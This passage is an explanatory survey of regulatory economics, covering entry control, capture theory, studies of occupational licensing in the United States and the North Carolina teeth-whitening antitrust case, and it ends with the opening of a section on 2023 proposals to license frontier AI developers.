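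The Telecommunications Act of 1996 applied a similar bargain nationally. It overrode state laws that prohibited local competition. Established local companies had to connect their networks to those of rivals, lease parts of their networks to rivals and sell them service at wholesale prices. In return, a regional company could sell long distance in its home region once the FCC found that it had met a 14-point checklist. The FCC gave the first approval, to Bell Atlantic in New York, in December 1999, and approvals covered every state in the regional companies' territory by the end of 2003.

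Local companies spent years challenging in court the FCC's rules requiring them to lease lines to competitors, and in 2004 the D.C. Circuit, which had earlier allowed Execunet, struck down important parts of those rules. Competitors had only about a fifth of local lines in 2005. The most lasting competition for household telephone service came from mobile and cable companies, which had their own connections to customers and needed the local companies only to exchange calls.

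The regional companies also merged. SBC bought Pacific Telesis in 1997, Ameritech in 1999 and AT&T itself in 2005, taking the AT&T name, and then bought BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997, became Verizon when it merged with GTE in 2000, and bought MCI in 2006. Qwest acquired US West in 2000. These mergers left three companies where there had been seven. All three sold both local and long-distance service, as the old Bell System had, but the law required them to connect their rivals' calls.

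## How economists explained entry control, from 1959

Until about 1960 most economists assumed that regulation did roughly what its supporters promised, and that state commissions, for example, kept electricity cheaper than it would otherwise have been. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, George Stigler and Claire Friedland were the first to test this, in 1962. They could find no significant effect on rates. In the same year Averch and Johnson described how rate-of-return rules could reward waste. Much of the new work came from economists at Chicago, who studied who gains when a government controls entry.

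### Coase on selling frequencies

In his 1959 article on the FCC, Ronald Coase asked why an agency should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi company, an oil prospector or a broadcaster, when the price system could do it. Leo Herzel, a Chicago law student, had suggested in 1951 that the government sell the rights to frequencies. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) traces Herzel's idea to a book by the economist Abba Lerner on how a socialist system could use prices.

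Coase noticed that the FCC was treating how radio frequencies could be used and who could use them as a single decision. The government could define a right to broadcast, sell it, and let the owners make their own deals afterwards. Two stations that shared a frequency could swap hours, or one could buy the other out. Coase thought the aim was to get the most value from the airwaves, which might mean accepting some interference.

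Suppose a new station would earn $300,000 a year, but its signal would cost a neighbouring station $100,000 in lost listeners. An agency trying to minimise interference would turn it down. If the neighbour owned the right to a clear signal, the newcomer could pay it $150,000 and both would gain. An agency could reach the same result only if it knew both figures. Coase thought an agency usually would not know them, because it had no prices to measure benefits and could not know everything known to the businesses that might use radio. It therefore held long investigations and resorted to arbitrary rules.

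Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, objected that a market would work only if competition in the industry was nearly perfect. Coase replied that an official allocation scheme also costs money, makes mistakes and can encourage monopoly, so even a flawed market might do better. Later critics argued that radio rights are unusually hard to define, since an AM signal reaches different distances by day and by night. Hazlett and his co-authors answer that regulators face the same problem. The FCC dealt with it by requiring wide gaps between stations, which left about 83% of local television channels empty even after the change to digital broadcasting. Private owners would also have disputes over the limits of their rights, though, and settling those in court would cost money.

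When Coase presented his proposal to the FCC in 1959, the first question was whether it was "all a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Even the editors of the journal that published his article thought he was wrong about how to treat harm to others. His answer became *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), one of the most cited papers in economics. By the end of 2008 the FCC had auctioned 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion.

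Selling licences does not by itself lower prices for customers. In the first section's example, the government licensed only 40 units. It could have auctioned the licences and collected the $800 rent, but buyers would still have paid $60 instead of $40. Coase knew that an auction was a limited reform if the FCC kept dictating how each frequency could be used.

### Friedman on medicine

Friedman began by observing that the demand for a licensing law comes from the trade, almost never from customers it has cheated. Barbers care a great deal about the rules for barbering and will travel to the state capital to argue for them, while their customers spend too little on haircuts to make the trip. He thought this made it surprising that there were not far more such laws. As a remedy, he proposed a general presumption against them, which would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted one.

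He also collected requirements that had nothing to do with competence. Texas made pharmacists swear that they were not Communists, and the state of Washington required a similar oath from veterinarians. A music teacher in the District of Columbia who had lost his job because he was alleged to be a Communist then had difficulty becoming a piano tuner.

Friedman chose medicine as his test case because the argument for licensing was strongest there. He argued that long compulsory training makes doctors better but scarcer, so some patients get no doctor or go to somebody worse. Suppose 100 patients receive care worth six points out of ten. If stricter rules raise quality to eight but leave 30 patients without care, the average falls to 5.6, counting no care as zero. Friedman also thought licensing discouraged experiments in how to organise medical work, such as giving routine tasks to people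 with less training. He proposed certification in place of licences. He expected large medical firms to develop and to check their own doctors to protect their reputations.

Early licensing of doctors and midwives was associated with fewer deaths, which is evidence against his proposal. But at that time most patients dealt with a single doctor or midwife, and few could rely on the reputation of a large organisation. His proposal makes more sense where patients have that option.

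### Stigler on why industries want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) turned observations like Friedman's into a general theory. He proposed that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Stigler began by asking why the American oil industry had a limit on imports instead of a cash subsidy. The limit cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, yet the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He explained that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business, while a quota kept the benefit among existing firms. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. It may also seek subsidies, help with fixing prices, and restrictions on substitutes, as when butter producers want the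 government to suppress margarine.

He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, and that controls on new banks had cut entry by 60%. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1966, even though they carried far more freight and regulators received more than 5,000 applications for new licences each year.

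Stigler argued that voters allow this because studying each policy isn't worth their time. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both. But the industry doesn't get everything it wants. Procedures cause delay, and outsiders win concessions such as television channels for small towns. Small firms also gain more influence than their size would give them in a market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. The legal scholar Coglianese notes that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate it with him.

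### How strong were Stigler's tests?

Stigler tested the theory twice. He first looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where roads were good.

For four-wheel trucks, all three predictions held. An extra 100 trucks per 1,000 farm workers was associated with a weight limit about 3,400 pounds higher, and an extra 100 miles in the average rail journey with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The three factors accounted for half the variation in limits between states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for a quarter, and the effect of road quality could have been due to chance.

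These results support the theory less strongly than they appear to. Any sensible government would allow heavier trucks on better roads. The evidence about railroads rests on the length of rail journeys, which were longest in big western states that differed from the rest of the country in many ways. The test also concerns one industry hampering another, so it provides little evidence about why truckers might want their own industry regulated.

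In his second test, Stigler examined which states licensed each of 11 occupations first. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large or concentrated in big cities, since either should make it politically stronger. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities mattered but size did not.

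The result for cities fits the opposite theory, that licensing protects customers, just as well. Stigler took concentration in cities as a sign that practitioners could organise, but Law and Kim later took city living as a sign that customers could not judge practitioners they did not know.

Stigler's tests were crude, according to a critique in ProMarket, which is published by the University of Chicago centre named after him, and he did not check whether other reasonable methods gave the same answer. Stigler himself claimed only a "modicum" of support. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) thought the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. The theory soon looked weaker still, because Congress removed most entry controls from airlines in 1978 and from trucking in 1980, against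 the wishes of the truckers and most of the airlines.

### Peltzman on why regulators stop short of monopoly

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, set out to explain why industries get less from regulation than they would like. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he modelled a regulator who tries to maximise political support. The regulator wins votes by transferring money to the industry and loses votes by taking it from customers, and stops when one more dollar would lose as many votes as it wins.

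The example in the first section shows why that point comes before full monopoly. Demand was P = 100 − Q and each unit cost $40. A monopolist would charge $70, sell 30 units and make a profit of $900. But raising the price from $69 to $70 adds only $1 to profit and costs buyers about $30. A regulator who worries at all about losing customers' votes would not allow that increase.

Let w be the support lost when buyers lose a dollar, compared with the support won when the industry gains one. The price that maximises support is

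P = (140 − 100w) / (2 − w)

If buyers have no political weight, w is 0 and the price is the monopoly price of $70. If buyers count as much as the industry, w is 1 and the price is $40. When w is one half, the price is $60, the same price that a cap of 40 units produced. Peltzman's own equations are more general because they allow the support from each extra dollar to shrink as the industry gets richer.

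The model implies that regulators have most to offer when an industry would otherwise be either competitive or a monopoly. With w at one half, an industry already charging $60 would gain nothing from regulation, but a competitive industry charging $40 would welcome it, and so would the customers of a monopolist charging $70. That helps explain why governments controlled prices both in trucking, where competition would have been easy, and in telephones, where it was harder.

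Peltzman also showed that a regulator would overcharge some groups of customers to give others a price below cost. AT&T's averaged long-distance rates, which helped callers on quiet routes, fit this pattern well. Peltzman and Stigler concluded at about the same time that no agency would serve a single interest.

### Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

In Peltzman's model, politicians trade only in money and votes, which leaves out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some southern states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that the bootleggers were willing to support with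 money.

In 1979, for example, a federal rule required new coal-fired power stations to remove a share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to low-sulphur western coal. For many of those companies, switching would have been a cheaper way to meet a simple limit on emissions.

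The two groups in such an alliance usually agree on the ban but disagree about the details. Both want the shops shut on Sundays, but only the Baptists want the police to raid the bootleggers. The exact form of a rule and how strictly officials enforce it against each group are therefore better evidence of who shaped it than the speeches made in its favour. In Hazlett's account of the 1927 Radio Act, educational stations were in something like the Baptists' position.

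Yandle's theory does not show that such a rule is bad. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so it is easy to find a bootlegger. The midwife laws had self-interested supporters and still seem to have saved lives.

### When a minimum standard helps, and who wants it too high

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons" supplied the main economic argument for standards. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland worked out when a minimum standard would help. The following example is close to one of Akerlof's.

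Sellers offer a service whose quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of his own service and will accept any price of q or more. Buyers value the service at 1.5 times its quality, so every sale would create a gain, but they cannot tell one seller's quality from another's. Competition among buyers pushes the price up to 1.5 times the average quality on offer.

If all sellers took part, the average quality would be 50 and buyers would pay 75. Sellers with quality above 75 would then leave. The average would fall to 37.5 and the price to about 56, so more sellers would leave, and so on until nobody traded.

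If the government bars anyone with quality below a minimum, m, and all the remaining sellers stay, their average quality is (m + 100)/2 and the price is 0.75 × (m + 100). The best sellers will stay only if that price is at least 100, which requires a minimum of at least 33.3. With a lower minimum, some trade returns, but the best sellers still leave.

| Minimum quality | Price | Share of all sellers who trade | Gain to a seller with quality 70 | Total surplus per potential seller |
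|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 40% | 0 | 8 |
| 33.3 | 100 | 67% | 30 | 22.2 |
| 60 | 120 | 40% | 50 | 16 |
| 70 | 127.50 | 30% | 57.50 | 12.75 |

The best minimum for society is 33.3. Raising it to 60 excludes sellers whose work buyers would have valued at more than it cost, and total surplus falls from about 22 to 16. But a seller with quality 70 gains 50 instead of 30, and would prefer a minimum of 70. Sellers who already meet the minimum therefore have a reason to support a standard that is too strict, and they can truthfully say that it improves average quality. The people it excludes have not started work and may not know they have lost anything.

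Leland warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard might well set it wrong, and usually had reason to set it too high. He thought a standard was more likely to help where customers care a great deal about quality, place little value on poor service, and would not buy much less if the price rose. It was also more likely to help where quality is cheap to provide. Surgery meets the three conditions about customers, but long training makes good surgery expensive to provide. Haircutting meets few of the four conditions.

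Friedman's alternative does better in this example when the authority sets the bar too high. If a mark at 60 is only a certificate, a second organisation could certify everyone above 20. Sellers between 20 and 60 could then charge 60, which would raise the total surplus by 8 to 24, more than the best licence achieves. A licence set at 60 would make it illegal for those sellers to sell at all. The second certificate works only if buyers trust both marks and know the difference between them.

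### Protection without capture

Stigler and his followers tended to treat an advantage for established firms as a sign that they had influenced the regulator. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter disputed this in *Protection without Capture* (2004), using a model of an agency that approves products one at a time, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. The agency learns more about a product by studying it longer, but patients have to wait in the meantime. Carpenter showed that such an agency may approve the first products faster than later ones even if it does not favor any company.

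Suppose the nth month of reviewing a drug prevents 120/n deaths, so each extra month prevents fewer than the last. If a disease has no treatment, each month of delay leads to 20 deaths. The agency should approve the first drug after six months, when the deaths prevented by another month of review have fallen to 20. Once that drug is available, a second one would save only five more lives a month, so the agency should study it for 24 months. The second company waits four times as long, but its longer wait would not be evidence of favouritism. In a later study of FDA decisions, Carpenter and his colleagues found that later drugs for a condition tended to take longer.

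The advantage is still entrenchment, but removing it could take a change in the rules rather than getting rid of lobbyists. The agency might count the lower prices that a second drug would bring, which would give it more reason to avoid delay. The rules could also let a newcomer rely on what the regulator has already learned. Since 1984, American law has allowed makers of generic drugs to show that their product matches an approved one instead of repeating the original safety trials.

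### What a charge of capture has to prove

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book they edited, Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently steers away from the public interest and towards its own interest. To prove capture, they argue, an accuser must give an account of what the public interest required that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted deliberately in a way that plausibly caused a good part of the change.

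Stigler's trucking test does not show whether weight limits were stricter than necessary, because he did not work out how much weight each state's roads could bear. The FCC's 1945 decision to move FM radio suited AM station owners but may have been an honest mistake. The low-power FM case is much stronger, because broadcasters lobbied for a spacing rule that independent tests later showed was stricter than necessary.

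Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less valuable but still worth having. The low-power FM case looks like weak capture because spacing rules between radio stations are worth having, so the sensible remedy was to change one rule, as Congress eventually did. Repealing the whole system would have been right only if the capture were strong, which is much harder to show.

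## What occupational licensing has been found to do, from the 1950s

State legislatures passed new rules for occupations at their fastest rate in the early 1970s, around the time Stigler was explaining why trades want them. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) dates the laws on more than 250 occupations and estimates that licensing covered about 5% of American workers in 1950 and at least 20% today. States still differ on which jobs need a licence, so economists can compare the same job with and without one.

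### Counting licensed workers

The official figure, from a household survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was 21.6% of employed people in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figure leaves out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

The two counts happen to agree but measure different things. Carollo and colleagues counted everyone in an occupation that the law covers, whether or not they had a licence. The survey counts people who report a licence, including some who don't need it for their current job. Since such surveys have existed for only about a decade, nobody knows how many people held a licence in 1950.

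Some people also answer the survey wrongly. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, looked at 32 occupations that every state licenses, including medicine and law, and found that only 68% of the people in them said they had a licence. Counting only those who say their job requires their licence makes the total implausibly low. The LMI Institute, which publishes state versions of the figures, points out that the questions also cannot separate people who hold only a licence from those who hold a certification as well.

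Until 1950 licensing spread almost entirely through new laws. Between 1950 and 1990, growth in jobs that already needed a licence contributed about as much as new laws did. Certification and registration became less common over the same period, so legislatures were increasingly choosing licensing, the strictest of the three. Healthcare and social services now employ just over 10% of workers but account for about a third of licensed employment.

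Carollo and colleagues also have new evidence on whether states license occupations to protect customers or practitioners. States generally licensed occupations earlier if they involved complex tasks, more independence and more contact with the public, although many widely licensed jobs pose little apparent risk. In the nine professions for which the researchers knew when practitioners founded each state association, the chance that a state regulated the profession rose by 20 percentage points within five years of the founding. That timing fits lobbying well, although practitioners may sometimes have founded an association because a law was already likely. Competition from recent immigrants also made regulation more likely, and Carollo and colleagues repeat this finding in a version revised in June 2026.

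### Pay, employment and the 12% loss

Licensed workers earn about 30% more than unlicensed ones, but they are also older and better educated. Kleiner and Soltas therefore compared occupations instead of individuals, using survey answers from 624,723 workers between 2015 and 2018. Dispensing opticians, who fit glasses to a prescription, need a licence in 21 states, including Texas but not Louisiana.

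Suppose opticians earn 18% more in Texas than in Louisiana, while workers in other occupations earn 5% more. Kleiner and Soltas would attribute the remaining 13 points to the licence. They made this comparison across all states and hundreds of occupations at once, and measured licensing law by the share of workers in each state and occupation who reported having a licence. The comparison is fair only if nothing else that affects pay varies in the same pattern as licensing. A well-organised trade might, for example, win both a licence and higher pay. Allowing for union membership and private certification changed the results little, but they acknowledge that they do not fully understand why states' policies differ.

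"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that licensing an occupation raises hourly wages by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, and reduces employment by 29%. These are differences in logarithms, and the last is equivalent to an ordinary fall of about 25%. People also enter the occupation about 1.1 years later, and extra schooling explains only 0.4 years of that delay.

The wage result held up well under other methods, ranging from 12% to 17%, but the employment result did not. When Kleiner and Soltas compared each occupation only with similar ones in the same state, the estimated fall in employment shrank to about 8% and could have been due to chance. Makridis and McLaughlin (2024) offer some support for a real effect, finding with a different measure that 10% more regulatory restrictions on an occupation raised wages by 3.3% and reduced employment by 4.4%, mostly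 in low-wage jobs.

To judge whether licensing is worthwhile, Kleiner and Soltas used what workers and customers chose to do. If higher pay fully made up for the extra training, as many people would enter the occupation as before. If better service fully made up for higher prices, customers would not cut their total spending on it. The losses are therefore roughly

Workers' loss = fall in employment / σ

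Customers' loss = 1.2 × fall in total wages / (ε − 1)

where σ measures how readily workers change occupation when pay changes, and ε how readily customers go elsewhere when the price rises. Kleiner and Soltas took 3 as their main value for both, based on earlier research. Their published losses imply a fall in employment of about 24%, which is closer to their alternative estimates than to the 29%. Workers therefore lose 24% / 3, or about 8%. Total wages change by 15% + 3% − 24%, a fall of 6%, so customers lose 1.2 × 6% / 2, or a little under 4%.

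The total loss from licensing is about 12% of everything workers and customers gain from the occupation's existence, and workers bear about 70% of that loss. The 12% figure depends heavily on the assumed values.

| Assumption | Workers' loss | Customers' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (σ = 3, ε = 3) | 8.1% | 3.5% | 11.6% |
| Workers rarely change occupation (σ = 1.5) | 16.2% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
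| Workers change occupation easily (σ = 6) | 4.0% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Customers have few alternatives (ε = 1.5) | 8.1% | 14.1% | 22.2% |
| Customers have many alternatives (ε = 6) | 8.1% | 1.4% | 9.5% |

The customers' loss could be due to chance in every row. Customers seem to value the service more when its providers are licensed, enough to offset about 80% of the price increase.

Workers lose from licensing because higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of training. Trades still ask for these laws, most of which grandfather at least some people already in the trade, who get the higher wages without the cost of the training. A law can therefore leave workers worse off as a group even though every current practitioner supports it.

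The 12% does not apply to medicine or law. Every state requires a licence to practise either, so there are no unlicensed states to compare with, and Kleiner and Soltas left out all 32 occupations that every state licenses. They found that customers value a licence more in occupations that more states license. If that trend holds at the extremes, a licence would add nothing to customers' valuation in an occupation that no state licenses, and about 50% in one that every state licenses. A 50% increase is large enough to make licensing doctors worthwhile, but it is an extrapolation.

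The calculation also leaves out harm to strangers, such as people walking past a badly run building site. To cancel the loss, licensing would have to prevent harm worth about 8.6% of the value of the service for each year of required training. Kleiner and Soltas think a benefit that large is implausible for the occupations they studied, though they know of no good evidence on the question.

### Home repairs bought online

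Wages measure only indirectly what customers pay and get. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses records of more than a million requests on a website where people hire painters, plumbers and other tradespeople. A customer describes the job, a few professionals send quotes, and the customer can see each one's price, reviews and sometimes a badge for a verified licence.

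Professionals uploaded proof of their licence, and the website typically took about six days to check it before showing a badge. Because the delay did not depend on who the professional was, Farronato and colleagues could compare the same licensed person just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge had no detectable effect on the chance of being hired, whereas a professional's first review raised it immediately. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home services, fewer than 1% named licensing among their three main reasons for choosing someone.

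Customers may have assumed that everyone had a licence. In the survey, 61% were sure that the person they hired had one, but most of them had found out only when they signed the contract. To learn whether licensing improved the work, Farronato and colleagues compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. An average rule required someone to be 18, pay $206 in fees and pass two exams. Rhode Island's rule for plumbers, one standard deviation stricter than average, required them to be 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience.

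A step of that size reduced the number of quotes by 2.2% and raised the price customers paid by 3.2%. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the website again. Prices rose mainly for large jobs. The increase was about 21 percentage points greater for jobs likely to cost more than $1,000 than for smaller jobs, although this estimate is imprecise.

Customer satisfaction is a limited measure of quality, because a homeowner may not discover for years that a roofer ignored basic safety measures, and a neighbour harmed by bad wiring leaves no review. The records are also too few to detect rare disasters. The evidence is therefore good for painting but weaker for electrical work, where the main reason for a licence is a danger that customers cannot see.

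The Institute for Justice (2022), which campaigns against licensing, compared Yelp ratings in neighbouring states with different licensing rules. It found no significant difference in seven of nine comparisons, and better ratings under the lighter rules in the other two. These ratings also miss dangers that customers cannot see.

### Nurse practitioners, teachers and lawyers

Licences also divide work between professions. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat many common conditions. Some states let them work independently, while others require a doctor's supervision. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to compare prices for a routine child check-up, which either a doctor or a nurse practitioner can provide. Stricter rules raised the price by 3% to 16%. Where nurse practitioners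 had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, so the rules were protecting some of the doctors' income.

The researchers found no sign that the stricter rules improved quality or safety, but later studies have found conflicting effects on health when nurse practitioners gain independence. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found that parents rated their children's health better after states granted it. Ahn, an economist at Ohio State University, found that patients with several chronic illnesses saw nurse practitioners more often and got more diagnoses, but that people reported worse health and nurse practitioners did not always follow guidelines on antibiotics. Some of the decline in reported health could come from the diagnoses, since people who learn they have diabetes may rate their health lower, but the antibiotic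 result is harder to dismiss.

Teaching offers the clearest modern example of a gain in quality. In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, Larsen, Ju and colleagues followed changes in state requirements from 1991 to 2007 and judged teachers' quality by how selective their colleges had been. Stricter rules, especially on academic coursework, kept out the least qualified secondary school teachers and did not significantly lower quality in poor districts or those with many minority students. Some strong candidates also stayed away, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

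A selective college is only a rough sign of a good teacher. Larsen cautioned that the research did not measure how much students learned, according to *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers*, from Stanford's SIEPR. Deneault and Riehl's *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?* does measure it, using evidence from Texas, where for-profit companies began offering shorter, cheaper teacher training. It found that students' results did not suffer. The total number of teachers and their average pay did not change, so the main effect was to save new teachers time and money. The two results are compatible, because a rule can change where teachers went to college without changing how well they teach.

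In the 1980s four states stopped letting graduates of some law schools practise without passing the bar exam. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, compared how often state authorities publicly disciplined lawyers who had passed the exam and lawyers who had not needed to. There was no real difference in the first ten years of their careers, but after 20 years the lawyers who had not taken the exam had a modestly worse record. A study that stopped after ten years would have missed the exam's benefit, and few studies of licensing follow people for that long.

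Studies of licensing rarely find clear gains in quality. Farronato and colleagues list studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants and physicians in which stricter rules had no effect on quality or reduced it. Most of these studies compare stricter licensing with looser licensing, not with having no licensing at all. The early laws on doctors and midwives introduced minimum standards where there had been few or none, and more lives were at stake. A first basic requirement may well do good while later additions do little.

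### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Licensing boards can also extend a licence to new kinds of work without asking the legislature. North Carolina's dental board consisted of six dentists, a dental hygienist and one consumer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015). The state's dentists elected the six dentists.

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By about 2003, other people were doing it in shopping malls and salons for much less. The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) recounts that dentists then complained to the state dental board, mostly about their new competitors' low prices and seldom about harm to customers. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry.

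From 2006 the state's dental board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead, telling non-dentists who whitened teeth, and their suppliers, to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, so a kiosk owner who received one had to choose between closing and risking prosecution. The board could have asked a court to rule that whitening was dentistry, but then it would have had to prove its case. It also wrote to the owners of shopping malls and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its own licence holders. Whitening by anyone but dentists soon disappeared from the state.

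The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, charged the board with illegally excluding competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency, and since 1943 the Supreme Court had held that antitrust law does not stop a state from restricting competition as a matter of its own policy. Private parties acting under state authority get the same immunity only if the state clearly intends the restriction and actively supervises them.

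In February 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The Court described a few constant requirements for that supervision. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. Having that power without using it is not enough, and the supervisor must not work in the market itself.

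Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that the board was plainly a state agency and that the majority had set an unclear test. He asked how many practitioners it takes to control a board, and when a member counts as active in the market. He also pointed out that industries can capture agencies that have no practitioners on them, as happened at the FCC. But a dentist on a dental board has a direct financial interest in its decisions, even if nobody has lobbied him.

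The ruling put unsupervised boards of practitioners under the same antitrust law as private trade associations, but it did not ban boards of practitioners or make all their restrictions illegal. NASBA, the national association of accountancy boards, reported in *The US Supreme Court's Decision in NC Dental Board* (2015) that some states had quickly created supervisors by executive order or legislation, and it warned against "knee-jerk reactions". The North Carolina Medical Board (2024) lists a Maryland bill that required department heads to write rules for supervising such boards. A Massachusetts proposal would have let the state's licensing director reject board decisions, and Minnesota considered a new office to review how boards punished unlicensed work.

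The decision soon affected a lawsuit in Texas, where the medical board had required doctors to examine patients in person before prescribing some medicines. Teladoc, which offers consultations by telephone and video, sued the board under antitrust law, as the law firm Robinson Bradshaw describes in *Antitrust Law, Licensing Boards and North Carolina Dental*. A federal judge blocked the rule and refused to treat the board as immune. Texas changed its law on remote consultations in 2017.

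Some board members feared having to pay damages personally. The American Antitrust Institute (2017) found no support for that fear in the cases decided by then, but agreed that states could not be sure how much supervision was enough. In Robinson Bradshaw's view, an independent agency with full power to veto a board's decisions still does not provide enough supervision if it approves them after only a cursory look.

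Most states have kept their boards as they were. Ten years after the ruling, no state had reduced practitioners' control of its dental board, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *State licensing boards continue to ignore Supreme Court's decade-old antitrust warning*. Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had added industry members, and Texas had removed public seats. In eight states the governor had to choose dental members from lists that dental associations supplied. The foundation brings lawsuits against regulation, but its counts come from statutes that anyone can check. It also claims, in *A decade later, state licensing boards still rig the system*, that most states have only appointed an official to approve whatever the boards decide. That claim is a judgment and is harder to verify.

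### Which reforms have worked?

One reform, often called a sunrise review, is to examine a proposed licence before the legislature creates it. The trade must show that unlicensed work harms the public and that a milder rule would not be enough. The Institute for Justice has written a model sunrise review law. Reviewing at this stage is useful because practitioners have just organised and the people they would exclude usually have not. There is little evidence of what these reviews achieve. States now pass far fewer licensing laws than in the early 1970s, but that may be mostly because the occupations they were most likely to license are already licensed.

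Another reform ends licensing requirements or boards on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio have such sunset laws, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University. Many states passed similar laws in the late 1970s, yet in 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in the previous 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. By the time a requirement comes up for renewal, licence holders have paid for their training and want a return on it, while the people the requirement kept out have found other work.

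Mississippi's governor and other elected officials can review the rules that boards write. Reviewing rules is easier than abolishing a licence, and it provides the supervision that the Supreme Court asked for. It works only if the officials are willing to reject a board's rules.

Recognition of other states' licences has spread fastest. *Rethinking Occupational Licensing* (Policy Interns, 2025) counts 26 states with some form of universal recognition by 2024. These states generally accept people licensed in good standing elsewhere without making them repeat their training, though many add conditions. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner found that people in occupations with state-specific exams moved between states less than others, and that lawyers moved more after states agreed to recognise each other's licences. For doctors, *Deregulate Medical Licensing* (Jacobsen, 2025) reports on a paper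 by Yun taek Oh and Kleiner which suggests that easier licensing improves patients' choice.

The gain from recognising other states' licences is limited, because only about 1.5% of workers move to another state in a year. Recognition helps experienced people who already have a licence, but not people trying to get their first.

Under interstate compacts, member states honour each other's licences or speed up applications. The oldest large compact, for nurses, began in 2000. The economists Christina DePasquale and Kevin Stange studied more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers as states joined it, and found no increase in the number of nurses working or in how often they moved, even near the borders of member states. Compacts may still make it easier to treat patients in another state by video. They also commit members to common entry standards, which makes it harder for one state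 to relax its own.

The most far-reaching reform is to replace a licence with certification, as Friedman proposed, or with nothing. States have seldom tried this, so most of the evidence comes from places where a requirement never existed or ended for some other reason. *Research*, from CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, reports that after Houston stopped licensing Uber drivers, the new drivers were indistinguishable from licensed ones in customer ratings and driving. But Uber collected ratings on every trip, which an ordinary taxi company might not have done.

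Certification works only if customers pay attention to the certificate, and the buyers of home repairs ignored the licence badge even when they could see it. They seem to have relied on reviews instead. In the published version of their study, Farronato and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. A certificate may therefore be most useful to a newcomer who has no reviews yet. In some occupations, though, newcomers already have to get a private association's certificate because the law requires it for a licence.

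## The debate over licensing frontier AI developers, from 2023

Demands for an occupational licence usually come from people who already do the work. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar request for AI. He asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon made much the same proposal.

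In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a new AI agency, licences and more liability for developers, as *Reason* reported. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, two campaign groups backed a tiered licensing system like the senators'.

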